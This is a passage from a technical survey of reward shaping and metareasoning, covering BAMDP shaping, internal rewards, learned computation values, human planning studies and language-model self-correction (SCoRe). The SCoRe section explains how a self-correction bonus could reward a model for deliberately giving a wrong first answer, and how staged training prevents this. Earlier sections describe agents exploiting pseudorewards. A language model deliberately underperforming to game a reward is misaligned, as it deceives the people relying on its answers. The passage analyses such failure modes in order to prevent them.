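The potentials described so far depend on where the agent is, what it does or when it does it. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) lets the potential depend on everything that has happened to the agent since it began to learn.

A Bayes-adaptive MDP, or BAMDP, treats learning itself as a Markov decision process. Its state combines the agent's physical state s with the history h of every state, action and reward so far. A policy for this process is a complete learning algorithm, since it gives an action for every possible past. The designer also needs a prior, which gives the probability of each task the agent might face. The Bayes-optimal policy earns the most reward on average over those tasks, counting what it loses while still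 learning.

In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. A neighbouring bush has food worth 150 per step with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Moving between the plants gives −5, and γ is 0.95. Eating on the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. Going to the bush, tasting it, and returning if it is empty is worth about 600, so the best learner tries the bush. An agent that compares only fixed plans stays on the weed, because it values moving to the bush for good at 280 and doesn't allow for changing its behaviour after the first taste.

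Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a state in this process into two parts:

value of opportunity = V\*(s, h₀)

value of information = V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀)

Here h₀ is the starting history, when the agent has only its prior. If a caterpillar on the weed learned that the bush had food, its prospects would rise from 600 to 2,845. If it learned that the bush was empty, they would fall to 420. The value of information is about 2,245 in the first case and −180 in the second, or 62 on average. It can be negative because bad news lowers what the agent can expect, just as the change in m is negative when the preferred action turns out worse than it seemed. The average of 62 is the price Howard's decision-maker would pay to know in advance.

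An agent that only thinks stays where it is, so its value of opportunity doesn't change until it acts. Any value its computations add is value of information.

The split helps explain why pseudorewards fail. A reward for getting closer to a goal stands in for the value of opportunity. A reward for new or surprising observations stands in for the value of information, and it misleads the agent when those observations aren't useful. The standard example is a television that changes channel at random. An agent rewarded for failing to predict what it sees next will watch it forever, because it can never predict the next channel. The agent's history keeps growing, but nothing in it helps the agent earn more of the true reward, so the information has no value.

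### Potentials over everything the agent has learned

Lidayan and colleagues extend the 1999 theorem to this process, with the pseudoreward

F = γφ(h′) − φ(h)

where h′ is the history one step after h, and φ may be any function of the history. The potentials cancel as before, so the best learning algorithm stays the best and nearly optimal ones stay equally close to it. Lidayan and colleagues also prove the converse, that any other pseudoreward misleads the search for a learning algorithm in some problem. That proof is harder than in 1999 because rewards are part of the history, and so of the state.

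This version of the theorem applies to meta-reinforcement learning, in which an outer learner trains an inner agent to learn well. Only the outer learner receives the pseudorewards. In the test, the inner agent had ten pulls on two slot machines with payout probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and did not know which was which. Regret is the average reward lost by not always pulling the better machine, so an agent that chooses at random has a regret of 4.

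Without pseudorewards, the outer learner's agents explored too much at first, and it corrected this only gradually. To speed this up, Lidayan and colleagues based a pseudoreward on the number of pulls so far on whichever machine paid out first. When they used this count as a potential, regret fell sooner and the agent still ended up with the best strategy, but when they used it directly as a reward, the agent never reached the lowest possible regret. If the first payout comes from the worse machine, the direct reward makes staying with that machine more rewarding than switching. An agent that wins on its first pull and never switches collects 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 in pseudorewards before discounting, while the machines can pay at most 10.

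Ordinary reinforcement learning needs an extra condition. Here the agent is looking for a fixed policy for one task, and training judges each policy by one episode at a time. The history carries over from episode to episode. For an episode of N steps that begins with history h and ends with history h_N, the total is

true return − φ(h) + γᴺφ(h_N)

The agent can influence the last term. Other researchers have cancelled that term by adjusting the potential at the end of each episode, much as Grześ did. Lidayan and colleagues object that what an agent has learned is still useful after an episode ends. An agent that has finished deliberating about one chess move has no further use for its estimates of the rejected moves, so a final potential of zero makes sense there. But what it has learned about which kinds of computation help is still useful for the next move.

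They instead require that φ never decreases and has an upper limit, so it must eventually almost stop rising. They prove that for any margin ε, after some point in training, the policy with the highest shaped return falls short of the best policy by less than ε on the true reward. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If an episode ends early, the designer has to give the agent, all at once, the pseudorewards it would have received in the missing steps.

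In a simple case, an agent faces 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. The number of different levers it has tried never falls and cannot exceed 100. When pseudorewards used this number as the potential, a neural-network version of Q-learning tried more levers than it did without them and still settled on the right one. Lidayan and colleagues also tried a bonus for variety, equal to ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls. Pulling ten different levers earns a bonus of at least 23, more than the real reward, and the agent kept switching between the right lever and others.

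### The television and the car

Lidayan and colleagues built the noisy television into a row of eight states, S0 to S7. Each episode starts at S0 and lasts eight steps, and the only real reward is at S7. The agent can move left, move right or watch television. Watching has an effect only at S1 and S2, where it sends the agent to one of the two at random. A model learns to predict each move, and the agent's curiosity reward is a constant times the size of the model's error.

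The model predicts every ordinary move correctly after seeing it once, but it mispredicts the television half the time, however much it sees. At the smallest setting that reliably trapped the agent, the agent earned an average curiosity reward of 1 per step while watching. It learned to watch television and collected almost none of the real reward.

They then replaced the curiosity reward with two potentials. The first, for unfamiliar places, was 0 at S0, 1 at S1 to S3, and 3 from S4 onwards. Since S1 and S2 have the same potential, flipping between them brings only a loss from discounting, 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05 per step. The second was a smoothed version of the best accuracy the model had so far reached on a fixed set of moves. Watching television cannot raise it for long, because the model stops improving. With both potentials, the agent found the reward at S7 sooner than with no pseudorewards,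 and it didn't get stuck at the television. Each potential also worked on its own. The results are averages over 20 training runs.

The larger test used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car starts at the bottom of a valley and must first drive up the opposite slope to build momentum. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode ends when the car reaches the goal or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues compared three ways of using the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, with ten training runs of each.

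| Pseudoreward | Result |
|---|---|
| Four times the current distance | The car avoids the goal |
| Change in the current distance, as a potential | The car learns to reach the goal, but no faster than without pseudorewards |
| Change in the greatest distance so far, as a potential | The car learns to reach the goal sooner |

When the pseudoreward is four times the distance, a car more than 0.25 from the bottom gains more than the 1 it loses on each step. Reaching the goal would end those gains, so the car keeps swinging. Using the current distance as a potential is safe, but Lidayan and colleagues suggest that it may not help, because the car loses the pseudoreward again as soon as it rolls back to build up speed. If the potential is instead the greatest distance so far, it never falls, so the car keeps its credit for having learned to climb higher.

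These problems are small, and the designers had to find a suitable potential for each by hand, so the experiments support the theory better than they show how well it would work at scale. Of the three potentials in the Mountain Car test, though, only the history-dependent one both sped up learning and left the goal unchanged.

### Rewards for agents that cannot find the best policy

The work on potentials aims to leave the best policy unchanged, but Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) point out in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a real agent may be unable to find or follow that policy. In their optimal reward problem, the designer has an objective reward that measures success and chooses a separate internal reward for the agent to maximize. The best internal reward is the one that leads that particular agent to the highest objective reward.

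Their main example is a bird that looks for worms in a 3 by 3 grid. Walls divide the grid into three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The objective reward is 1 for each worm eaten.

In one experiment the bird could see only its own location, whether it was hungry, and whether the worm was in the same square. It planned far ahead but treated these observations as the complete state of the world, so it could not keep track of which corridors it had just checked. The internal reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. This second term, before weighting, is 0.9 for an action last taken ten steps ago and 0 for one repeated immediately.

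| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Maximizes the objective reward | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Maximizes the internal reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Remembers which corridors it has checked and plans accordingly | 0.1153 | 9 |

The bird that pursued worms directly did far worse than one that moved at random. The bird rewarded for doing things it had not done recently moved around the corridors, which made up for much of what it could not remember. Sorg and colleagues averaged these results over 200 trials of 200,000 steps each.

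That internal reward is not the change in any potential, since the bird can collect it indefinitely by wandering. By the 1999 converse, it must lead to a worse policy in some problem. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because the theorem concerns the best policy for each reward, and the bird, with its observations and model, could not work out the best policy for eating worms. Changing the reward changed which of its available policies it followed.

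An agent that plans its thinking only one computation ahead can gain in the same way. In the earlier example where each computation moves B up or down by 0.09, such an agent acts immediately and gets 0.6. A bonus of 0.02 for the first computation would make it start thinking, and it would then continue only if B rose, getting 0.605 on average. But the same bonus would lead both this agent and a perfect planner to waste a computation on a problem where thinking cannot help.

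Another of their experiments suggests that the benefit disappears once agents can plan far enough ahead. This time the bird could see the worm but looked only a limited number of steps ahead. With no planning, the internal reward made no difference. At intermediate depths it helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have. At a depth of eight steps, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, the objective reward was already optimal. A designer who gives an agent more computing power may therefore have to choose its internal reward again.

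The search for a good internal reward also takes computation. For each planning depth, Sorg and colleagues tested candidate rewards in long simulations and didn't count that computation against the agent. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis reduced it by adjusting the internal reward during the agent's lifetime. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) report that the search can be worth its share of a fixed computing budget. In small foraging tasks and in Othello, an agent that used part of its budget to find a better reward outperformed one that used all of it to pursue the objective reward.

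### Before the best policy is found

A potential keeps all policies in the same order, including the limited set that a small neural network can represent, but it doesn't determine which of them a learner will reach. If two policies are both 0.02 below the best, a learner might settle on one when trained with pseudorewards and on the other when trained without them.

Pseudorewards can change even how an agent ranks its options if it looks only k steps ahead. Over those steps they add up to γᵏΦ(s_k) − Φ(s₀), so the total includes the potential of the last state the agent considers, like the score a chess program gives to the last position it examines. This can help an agent that looks one computation ahead. Without pseudorewards, it counts only the penalty of 0.01 and never thinks, but using the change in m as a pseudoreward lets it count the one-step value too. A bad potential can make its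 choices worse in the same way.

Lidayan and colleagues put a limit on the damage. The policy that is best over k steps with the pseudorewards falls short of the true optimum by at most

2γᵏ ( φ_max + R_max γ/(1 − γ) )

where φ_max and R_max are the largest sizes of the potential and the reward. If both are 1 and γ is 0.95, the limit is 0.0014 for an agent that looks 200 steps ahead. For one that looks 20 steps ahead it is 14, which is little protection when no return can exceed 20. The formula gives no limit at all for deliberation, where γ is 1.

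Stopping training early raises a similar problem. The theorem for ordinary reinforcement learning guarantees that a bounded potential that never falls will eventually stop distorting the choice of policy, but it doesn't specify how long that will take. Lidayan and colleagues mention a television with endless new channels, which would distract an agent rewarded for novelty. If the television had only a million channels, the number of channels seen would be bounded and would never fall, as the theorem requires. The agent could still spend a million steps watching new channels, and if training ended before then, it might have learned to watch television.

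## 2012 to 2026: programs and people that learn how to deliberate

In most of those experiments, the agents were learning to act in a small world. Other researchers have trained programs, and people, to choose their own computations. Most of the programs learned from the true objective alone. When an estimate of a computation's value helped them, it usually informed the choice of the next computation rather than serving as a pseudoreward.

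### When another simulation cannot pay

The 1991 one-step formula can make an agent stop deliberating too early. Hay and colleagues used their model of deliberation to prove that stopping is the best policy if an agent following the formula would stop in the current belief state and in every belief state that further computations could lead to.

The limit of 21 simulations for an agent that knows A is worth 0.6 and starts with no information about B follows from this. Suppose the agent knows that A is worth λ and has simulated B n times. Another simulation helps most when the estimate for B also equals λ. It then succeeds with probability λ, and a success raises the estimate by (1 − λ)/(n + 3), so the benefit is

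λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3)

If λ is 0.6, the benefit is at most 0.024 after 7 simulations and 0.01 after 21, and this bound keeps shrinking as n grows. If the penalty for each simulation is 0.01, an agent following the formula will therefore stop after at most 21 simulations. This limit also makes the best policy easy to calculate, because up to 21 simulations can produce only 253 combinations of success and failure counts.

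When an agent chooses among three actions, the best computation can depend on an action whose value it already knows. In an example from Hay and colleagues, the first action is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability. The agent knows the value of the third. It can compute the exact value of the first or the second, and each computation subtracts 0.2 from its return. The table gives the average return, after these deductions, if the agent chooses as well as possible after its first step.

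| Value of the third action | Act at once | Examine the first action first | Examine the second action first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 1.013 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.138 | 1.200 |

When the third action is worth 1, the agent has something to fall back on if the second turns out badly, so examining the second becomes the better start. A rule that scores each action only on its own record would therefore sometimes choose the wrong computation. In bandit problems with independent machines and steady discounting, a rule of this kind is optimal, which is one more reason bandit rules transfer poorly to choosing computations.

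Hay and colleagues also proposed the blinkered policy, a compromise between the one-step formula and the best policy. It assumes that all later computations will concern the same action as the next one. This lets the agent solve a separate small problem for each action, comparing that action with the best of the others as if the alternative's value were fixed. In the earlier example where each computation moves B by 0.09, the blinkered policy finds the two-step plan that the one-step formula misses. It can still miss plans that combine computations about different actions.

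In simulated choices among 25 actions, the blinkered policy lost less reward than any other policy tested, including a bandit rule with a good stopping rule. The one-step policy gained little as the penalty for computation fell, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

Hay and colleagues modified Pachi, a strong Go program that normally uses UCT, a search rule that treats each position as a bandit problem. Their version used an upper limit on the value of information to decide which of its own possible moves to simulate next, and kept UCT for positions deeper in the tree. It stopped simulating when no simulation seemed worth its cost, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a 9 by 9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the original. Each setting was tested over 1,000 games, so the standard error of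 that win rate is about 1.5 percentage points. Playing strength depended on the cost assigned to a simulation, which the researchers chose by playing calibration games against the same opponent.

The advantage was greatest at intermediate numbers of simulations. With few simulations, stopping early led to poor moves, and with many, a few extra simulations on a later move helped little.

Hay later replaced the hand-written rule with a learned one. His thesis describes a family of search policies that includes UCT and AlphaGo's search rule, and he used reinforcement learning to look for better policies in that family. Training started from UCT, which already finds useful computations. In Hex, the learned policies beat UCT when the number of computations was small.

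### Learning how much a computation is worth

A neural network can learn to value computations from only the final reward and the penalty for thinking, but it needs many episodes. To reduce the learning needed, Callaway and colleagues gave their learner bounds on the benefit of a computation. If more computation never makes decisions worse on average, the benefit of starting with a particular computation and continuing well is at least the benefit of doing that computation and then acting, as in the 1991 formula, and at most the benefit of learning everything.

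Suppose A is worth 0.6 for certain, and the agent has never simulated B or C, whose chances of success could be anything from 0 to 1. Simulating B once raises its estimate to 2/3 half the time, for a benefit of 0.033. Learning the chances of both B and C exactly would bring 0.139. The gap is wide, so Callaway and colleagues added a third quantity, the benefit of learning everything that the computation is relevant to. Here that means the exact chance for B alone, which is worth 0.08. The learner estimates the value of a computation as

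w₁ × 0.033 + w₂ × 0.139 + w₃ × 0.08 − w₄ × cost

The first three weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, and can be larger because some computations are useful only with others, which the agent must then perform too. In each belief state, the agent performs the computation with the highest estimate, or stops if no estimate is above zero.

This leaves only three numbers to learn. The training program tries a set of weights, measures the average return over a batch of episodes, and uses the results so far to guess which weights to try next, a method called Bayesian optimisation. The return is the true objective, with no pseudorewards added.

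The first test was a yes-or-no prediction, where each computation gives a piece of noisy evidence and the agent gets 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Callaway and colleagues calculated the true value of a computation in every belief state and found the weights that fitted it best. When the penalty for each computation was 0.001, the best fit was 0.76 times the value of perfect information plus 0.46 times the one-step value, minus 4.5 times the penalty. When the penalty was 0.1, the best fit was the 1991 formula, the one-step value minus the penalty. At that penalty, at most one computation is worthwhile, so the agent has no reason to consider later ones.

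In the second test, an agent chose among two to five actions with unknown chances of success, and the penalty per simulation ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1. An agent that acted without simulating would average 0.5.

| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 |
| Learned weights | 0.654 |
| One-step formula | 0.60 |
| Neural network without the three quantities | 0.58 |
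| Always simulate as much as possible | 0.20 |

The neural network trained for more than 200,000 episodes and still did worse than the untrained one-step formula. Learning the weights took 10,000 episodes, plus 25,000 more to pick the best of five candidates. Almost all of the advantage came from the choice of quantities to weight, since learning only balanced them. The blinkered policy did slightly better when the penalty per computation was very small, but Callaway and colleagues point out that it scales less well and does not apply directly to planning.

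The blinkered policy's assumption fails in planning because one fact can affect several plans. If two routes share a bridge, learning that the bridge is closed changes the value of both. Callaway and colleagues therefore extended the policy for a comparison on planning problems. The extended version considers only computations that bear on the same plans as the first computation, and applies that restriction again at each later step. In trees where every location hides a reward of 1 or −1, it earned 0.368 per move, compared with 0.392 for the learned weights and 0.307 for the one-step formula.

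All of this ignores the time it takes to choose a computation. The last test included that time. It imagined an emergency where a tornado is coming and a manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard. Each computer simulation predicts whether one city will suffer severe damage.

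Before any simulations, a city's chance of severe damage is 0.1, so staying put has an expected cost of 2. Evacuating costs 1, so the manager would evacuate. One reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 0.05 and the expected cost of staying to 1, which is no better than evacuating, so the one-step formula gives the first simulation no value. A second reassuring simulation lowers the expected cost to 0.67. Spreading 24 one-hour simulations evenly over 30 cities would therefore save nothing, while running two for the same city saves 0.285 on average.

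The learned policy took a few milliseconds to choose a simulation. To be cautious, Callaway and colleagues counted this as 3.6 seconds, which reduced the number of simulations it could run over the whole day by at most one. It still made better decisions than spreading the simulations evenly, for every simulation length they tried. Metareasoning suits this scenario because the simulations are so slow. Calculating the value of perfect information exactly takes exponentially longer as the number of unknowns grows, and the method needs an accurate model of what each computation might reveal. A program that thinks in fast, small steps may have neither the time for these calculations nor such a model.

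### Two neural search programs

The search program MCTSnets (2018) learned from positions where the right move was already known. The loss measured how far the program's answer was from that move, and the designers credited each simulation with the reduction in loss it caused.

Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gives to the right move, and that three simulations change this probability from 0.2 to 0.5, then to 0.4, then to 0.8. The loss goes from 1.61 to 0.69, 0.92 and 0.22. If each simulation's reward is the resulting fall in loss, the rewards are 0.92, −0.22 and 0.69. They add up to 1.39, the total fall in loss, so the program gets the most reward by reaching the best final answer. The negative reward also gives the program immediate feedback that the second simulation did harm.

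These rewards replace the final reward. Each one is the change in a potential, which is the negative of the loss. The same replacement taught the agent to fool itself in the earlier example with a misleading computation, because the potential there came from the agent's own beliefs. Here the potential depends on the right answer, so unfounded confidence raises the loss. Training this way requires knowing the right answer.

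Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023), in *Thinker*, trained an agent without giving it right answers to learn from. The agent learns a model of its world, such as a video game, and takes 19 imaginary steps in the model before each real move. In each imaginary step, it tries a move and decides whether to continue from there or go back to the real position. It gets the ordinary game reward for real moves and no reward for imaginary steps, so the rewards for thinking and acting can't conflict.

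The main test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto targets and can easily get a box stuck for good. After 50 million frames, the agent solved about 95% of the levels, while the same learning algorithm without imaginary steps solved 57%. When Chung and colleagues made the imaginary moves random, performance fell sharply, so the agent benefited from choosing what to imagine, not only from having a model. It learned to follow one plan deeply and to go back when it imagined a box getting stuck. Ten imaginary steps per move were enough for the best performance, while a standard tree search needs 2,000 simulations to do well at the puzzle.

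They also tried a pseudoreward for imaginary steps, called the planning reward, to help with the shortage of real rewards. It was meant to encourage the agent to raise the highest return it had found in any imagined line of play. They multiplied it by a factor that fell steadily from 1 to 0.

Whether rewarding that quantity meets the 1999 condition depends on how the reward is given. If the agent received the highest return itself at each step, it would be rewarded 19 times for a good line found on the first imaginary step and once for the same line found on the last. Rewarding only the increase from one step to the next satisfies the condition only if the final value is also subtracted when the agent makes its real move, like the charge at the end of deliberation. Reducing the factor to zero limits the damage under any of these schemes because the agent ends its training on the true reward,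 but by then it may have picked up habits that it is slow to lose.

In the experiments, the planning reward sped up early learning slightly, but removing it had no significant effect on performance, and agents trained without it searched in a similar way. The agent's input mattered more. It included the average and highest return found so far for each move, and the judgement of a simpler policy that doesn't plan. The agent failed to learn without that policy's judgement, but it didn't need the summaries of returns as long as it had a memory in which to build its own.

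The agent always takes 19 imaginary steps, so it never learns when to stop thinking. Chung and colleagues list this fixed amount of planning and the amount of computation among the method's limitations.

### Teaching people to plan

A simulation can show that a reward would teach a certain kind of learner to think, but not whether people learn the same way or how much effort they are willing to put into thinking. Krueger, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) tested both in *Enhancing metacognitive reinforcement learning using reward structures and feedback*, using a game about planning flights. Each of six cities has flights to two others, and each flight earns or loses a displayed amount of money. The player has to find the most profitable route with a given number of flights.

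In the first experiment, 304 people recruited online solved three short practice problems and ten problems with four flights. For half of the participants, planning further ahead always earned more, and only planning the whole route gave a profit. For the others, the researchers added a fixed amount to every flight's payoff in half of the problems, so that even a careless route earned at least $10. In the other half they subtracted a fixed amount, so that even the best route lost at least $10.

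All the routes in a problem have the same number of flights, so the shift leaves the best route unchanged. But it makes the money a poor measure of how well someone planned. A person who thinks hard and loses $15, then chooses carelessly and wins $20, could easily conclude that thinking doesn't help. As with the badly chosen potentials on the grid, the best policy stays the same but is harder to learn.

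People with the informative rewards did better, and their scores rose over the ten problems. The other group's scores did not rise significantly. With four flights left, people with the informative rewards planned 2.96 steps ahead on average, and the other group planned 2.65. Krueger and colleagues tested for a trend in each group separately, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two trends.

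In most of life nobody can redesign the rewards, so the second experiment kept the uninformative ones and added feedback. Its 324 participants solved 16 training problems and then four test problems. After each training problem, people in the feedback group learned how far ahead they seemed to have planned, and had to wait before continuing if their route was not the best. The wait in seconds was

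7 × (2^(l − h) − 1)

where l is the number of flights and h the number of steps they had apparently planned. In a problem with three flights, someone who looked one step ahead waited 21 seconds, someone who looked two steps ahead waited 7, and someone who found the best route did not wait. The control group waited 8 seconds after every problem, about the average for the feedback group.

Krueger and colleagues took the idea of adding rewards during training from the 1999 theorem, but their waits are not changes in a potential. Without the waits, a player might reasonably decide that a slightly better route isn't worth the effort of planning it. The waits were meant to make that a bad decision, so they can change the best policy during training. The four test problems have no waits, which makes it possible to check whether players still use what they learned once the original trade-off returns.

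During training, the feedback group scored higher than the control group and improved, while the control group did not improve significantly. The feedback group also scored higher in the test, but the evidence there is weaker. The paper calls the difference nearly significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.063; a two-sided test would give about 0.13. The calculation also treats the four answers from each person as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Simulations had predicted that feedback would help in both training and the test. The experiment with people supports the prediction for training, but whether feedback helps in the test remains uncertain.

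Krueger and Griffiths (2018), in *Shaping Model-Free Habits with Model-Based Goals*, used the formula from the theorem, but only in simulation. They suggest that the mind might have two learning systems, one that forms habits and one that plans, and that the planning system could train the habit system through pseudorewards. For example, someone on a diet might enjoy a piece of pie and then feel guilty. On this account, the guilt is a negative pseudoreward from the goal of losing weight.

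The planner needs computation to calculate the potential. In a maze where the start was 24 steps from the goal, each round of planning spread knowledge of the goal's value one step further back. After 24 rounds, the habit learner found the shortest path on its first try, and further rounds only wasted time. Deciding how much to plan before starting to learn is therefore also a metareasoning problem. The study did not test whether guilt works this way in people, which would take experiments.

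To observe which computations people choose, Jain, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used a route-planning game with hidden rewards in *How do people learn how to plan?*. Players click on a location to uncover its reward, losing one point each time, and each click stands for one computation. The 39 participants played 31 rounds, in which the best strategy was an unusual one, to look at the ends of the routes first.

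Of the 39 people, 25 did well from the beginning, nine started badly and hardly improved, and five started badly but went from −14.7 points per round to 39.8. The researchers fitted several models of learning to each person. For the five who improved most, the best-fitting model learns the value of each click from features of the situation, much as the programs above do. For the 25 who started well, it was a model in which people choose among strategies they already have. Five people are very few to base a theory of learning on, but the split suggests that much of what looks like learning to think may be remembering strategies learned earlier.

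The model that learned the value of each click kept clicking after people would have stopped. Only 11.8% of its simulated players discovered the best strategy, compared with 54% of the people. Adding an extra penalty for each click did not fix this, but adding a separate rule for stopping helped. Under this rule, a player becomes more likely to stop once the best route found so far looks good enough, and in one version that standard falls with each click. An agent might therefore learn faster if it learns when to stop separately from what to think about. People may learn this way too, though Jain and colleagues tested the idea on the same 39 players whose behavior had revealed the problem.

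### Charging a program for its decisions

Programs that play video games usually decide at a fixed rate, whether or not anything is happening on the screen. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025; published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026), Orenstein, Chen and colleagues let a program choose its own rate and penalized it for each decision.

Compute DQN is a version of DQN, a standard program that learns Atari games from the screen. DQN picks an action every five frames, or 12 times a second. Compute DQN picks both an action and how long to repeat it, for 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames. Each decision subtracts a penalty c from the game reward, and repeating an action subtracts nothing. If a ball takes 40 frames to cross the screen, the program loses c by deciding once to hold still for all 40 frames, and 8c by deciding every five frames. Deciding more often helps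 only if the better timing earns more than the extra penalties, so the program has to learn from experience how much each decision is worth. Unlike the agents that deliberate before acting, it can't pause the game to think, and the ball keeps moving while it repeats an action.

Both programs trained for 40 million decisions, with ten training runs per game. The new one averaged 3.6 decisions a second instead of 12. It also scored higher, before subtracting any charges, in 75% of the 46 games compared. The largest gain was 487%, in Amidar, and the largest loss was 30%, in Demon Attack.

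The higher scores don't show that thinking less leads to better play, because the new program also played far more of each game. It decided less often, so at 3.6 decisions a second its 40 million decisions would last about 670 million frames, compared with 200 million for DQN. Orenstein and colleagues mention this as one possible cause of the higher scores, and note that repeating actions is known to help exploration and to make it easier to see which action led to a reward. The evidence that the program makes fewer decisions is stronger, at least once it has finished learning.

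The program also learned when decisions mattered. In Pong, it decided more often just before the ball reached its paddle and less often while the ball travelled towards the opponent. In Breakout, it decided more often when the ball became faster and the paddle shrank, and less often while the ball was trapped behind the wall of bricks.

The danger that the credit problem creates for any agent penalized for thinking appeared early in training on Breakout. Within the first million decisions, before it had learned to play well, the program halved its decision rate, because each decision then brought a penalty and almost no points. Once it had found sequences of actions that scored, it began to decide more often again. It may have recovered partly because it couldn't stop deciding altogether. Even at its slowest setting, it had to look at the screen one and a half times a second, so it kept collecting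 experience from which it could learn the value of a good decision. An agent that can act at once and end the episode doesn't have this protection.

A penalty for making decisions is not a pseudoreward if it equals the real loss from computing. In these experiments the penalty was set by convention to the average reward per time step that DQN had earned in the same game, because game points have no natural exchange rate with computer time. Orenstein and colleagues suggest doubling or halving it to make efficiency matter more or less. They also describe a case where no one has to choose a penalty. A controller that turns a solar panel towards the sun uses some of the electricity that the panel produces, so its reward can be the power left over for the grid.

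## 2024 to 2026: rewarding language models for revising an answer or making progress

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and every token takes computer time. Since 2024, researchers have rewarded such models for improving their answers along the way, which is close to Russell's idea of rewarding a useful change of mind.

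### A chain of reasoning as deliberation

The earlier terms also apply to written reasoning. A stretch of text is a computation, and the belief state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The preferred action is the answer the model would give if it had to stop there. The penalty for a computation is its length in tokens.

A chess program always has a preferred move on record, but a language model halfway through its reasoning may not have stated an answer, so researchers interrupt it to get one. *OS-Pruner* (2026), a paper on teaching models when to stop reasoning, uses a program that ends the reasoning after each step and opens the answer box, so that the model can write only a final answer, which the program then grades. Suppose the answer is wrong after each of the first four steps and right after every later one. A reward for a useful change of mind would go only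 to step 5, even if step 3 had set up the equation that step 5 solved. The one-step formula likewise ignores computations that only prepare for others.

In these experiments, the training problems have known answers, so the designer can reward the model's actual chance of being right instead of its confidence. As with MCTSnets, the model earns no reward for becoming more confident in a wrong answer. The need for known answers limits the method mostly to subjects like mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

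### SCoRe: a bonus for a better second answer

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini models to correct their own mistakes. The model answers a question, is told that there might be an error, and answers again. It gets the same instruction whether or not its first answer was right. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse at mathematics on its second attempt, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than it corrected.

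Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer improved both answers but not the difference between them. On the training problems, a model can do equally well by learning to correct itself or by giving its best answer first and repeating it, and it learned to repeat. Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, therefore adds a bonus to the reward for the second answer:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong, and α is 10. The table shows the reward for each answer.

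| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the first | Reward for the second, with bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 11r₂ − 9r₁, so a model trained on it would lose 9 for a right first answer. If it knew the answer, it would do best to answer wrongly first and then correct itself. The bonus is a change in a potential, but the 1999 theorem relies on a starting state that the agent can't influence. Here the telescoping sum starts at the first answer, which the model chooses.

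SCoRe avoids this problem because Kumar and colleagues train each answer only on its own reward, which is equivalent to a discount factor γ of 0. A right first answer then earns 1, with nothing subtracted. In general, the weight on a right first answer is 1 − γα, which for α = 10 is negative once γ exceeds 0.1. When Kumar and colleagues tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, which gives a weight of 0.2, the model went back to repeating its first answer.

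Training each answer separately also changes what the bonus does. Getting the second answer right instead of wrong now adds 11 to the reward whether or not the first answer was right. If the first was right, the second earns 1 instead of −10, and if the first was wrong, it earns 11 instead of 0. On average, the bonus therefore has the same effect as multiplying the reward for the second answer by 11, which makes that answer matter more but doesn't favour changing an answer over keeping it.

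The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to improve its second answer while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model, so it can't make them worse to leave itself something to correct. In the second, the model trains on both answers with the bonus, and the first answer's own reward encourages the model to get it right. Kumar and colleagues designed the stages to stop the model from merely repeating itself, but the stages also guard against deliberately weak first answers.

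| Test and model | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Mathematics, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Programming, before training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Programming, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

First answers improved in mathematics and fell by only 1.3 points in programming, so there is no sign that the models learned to get them wrong on purpose. In mathematics, most of the gain in self-correction came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Removing only the bonus lowered the share of correct second answers from 64.4% to 62.6%, a difference of nine problems out of 500, which could be due to chance. Leaving out the first stage instead lowered it to 61.4%.

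In 2024, Kumar and colleagues reported what was, to their knowledge, the first clearly positive result for a model correcting itself without outside help. They trained the model on only one round of correction. When they let it revise up to ten times, accuracy rose slightly after the second answer and then levelled off.

### Paying for a rise in the chance of success

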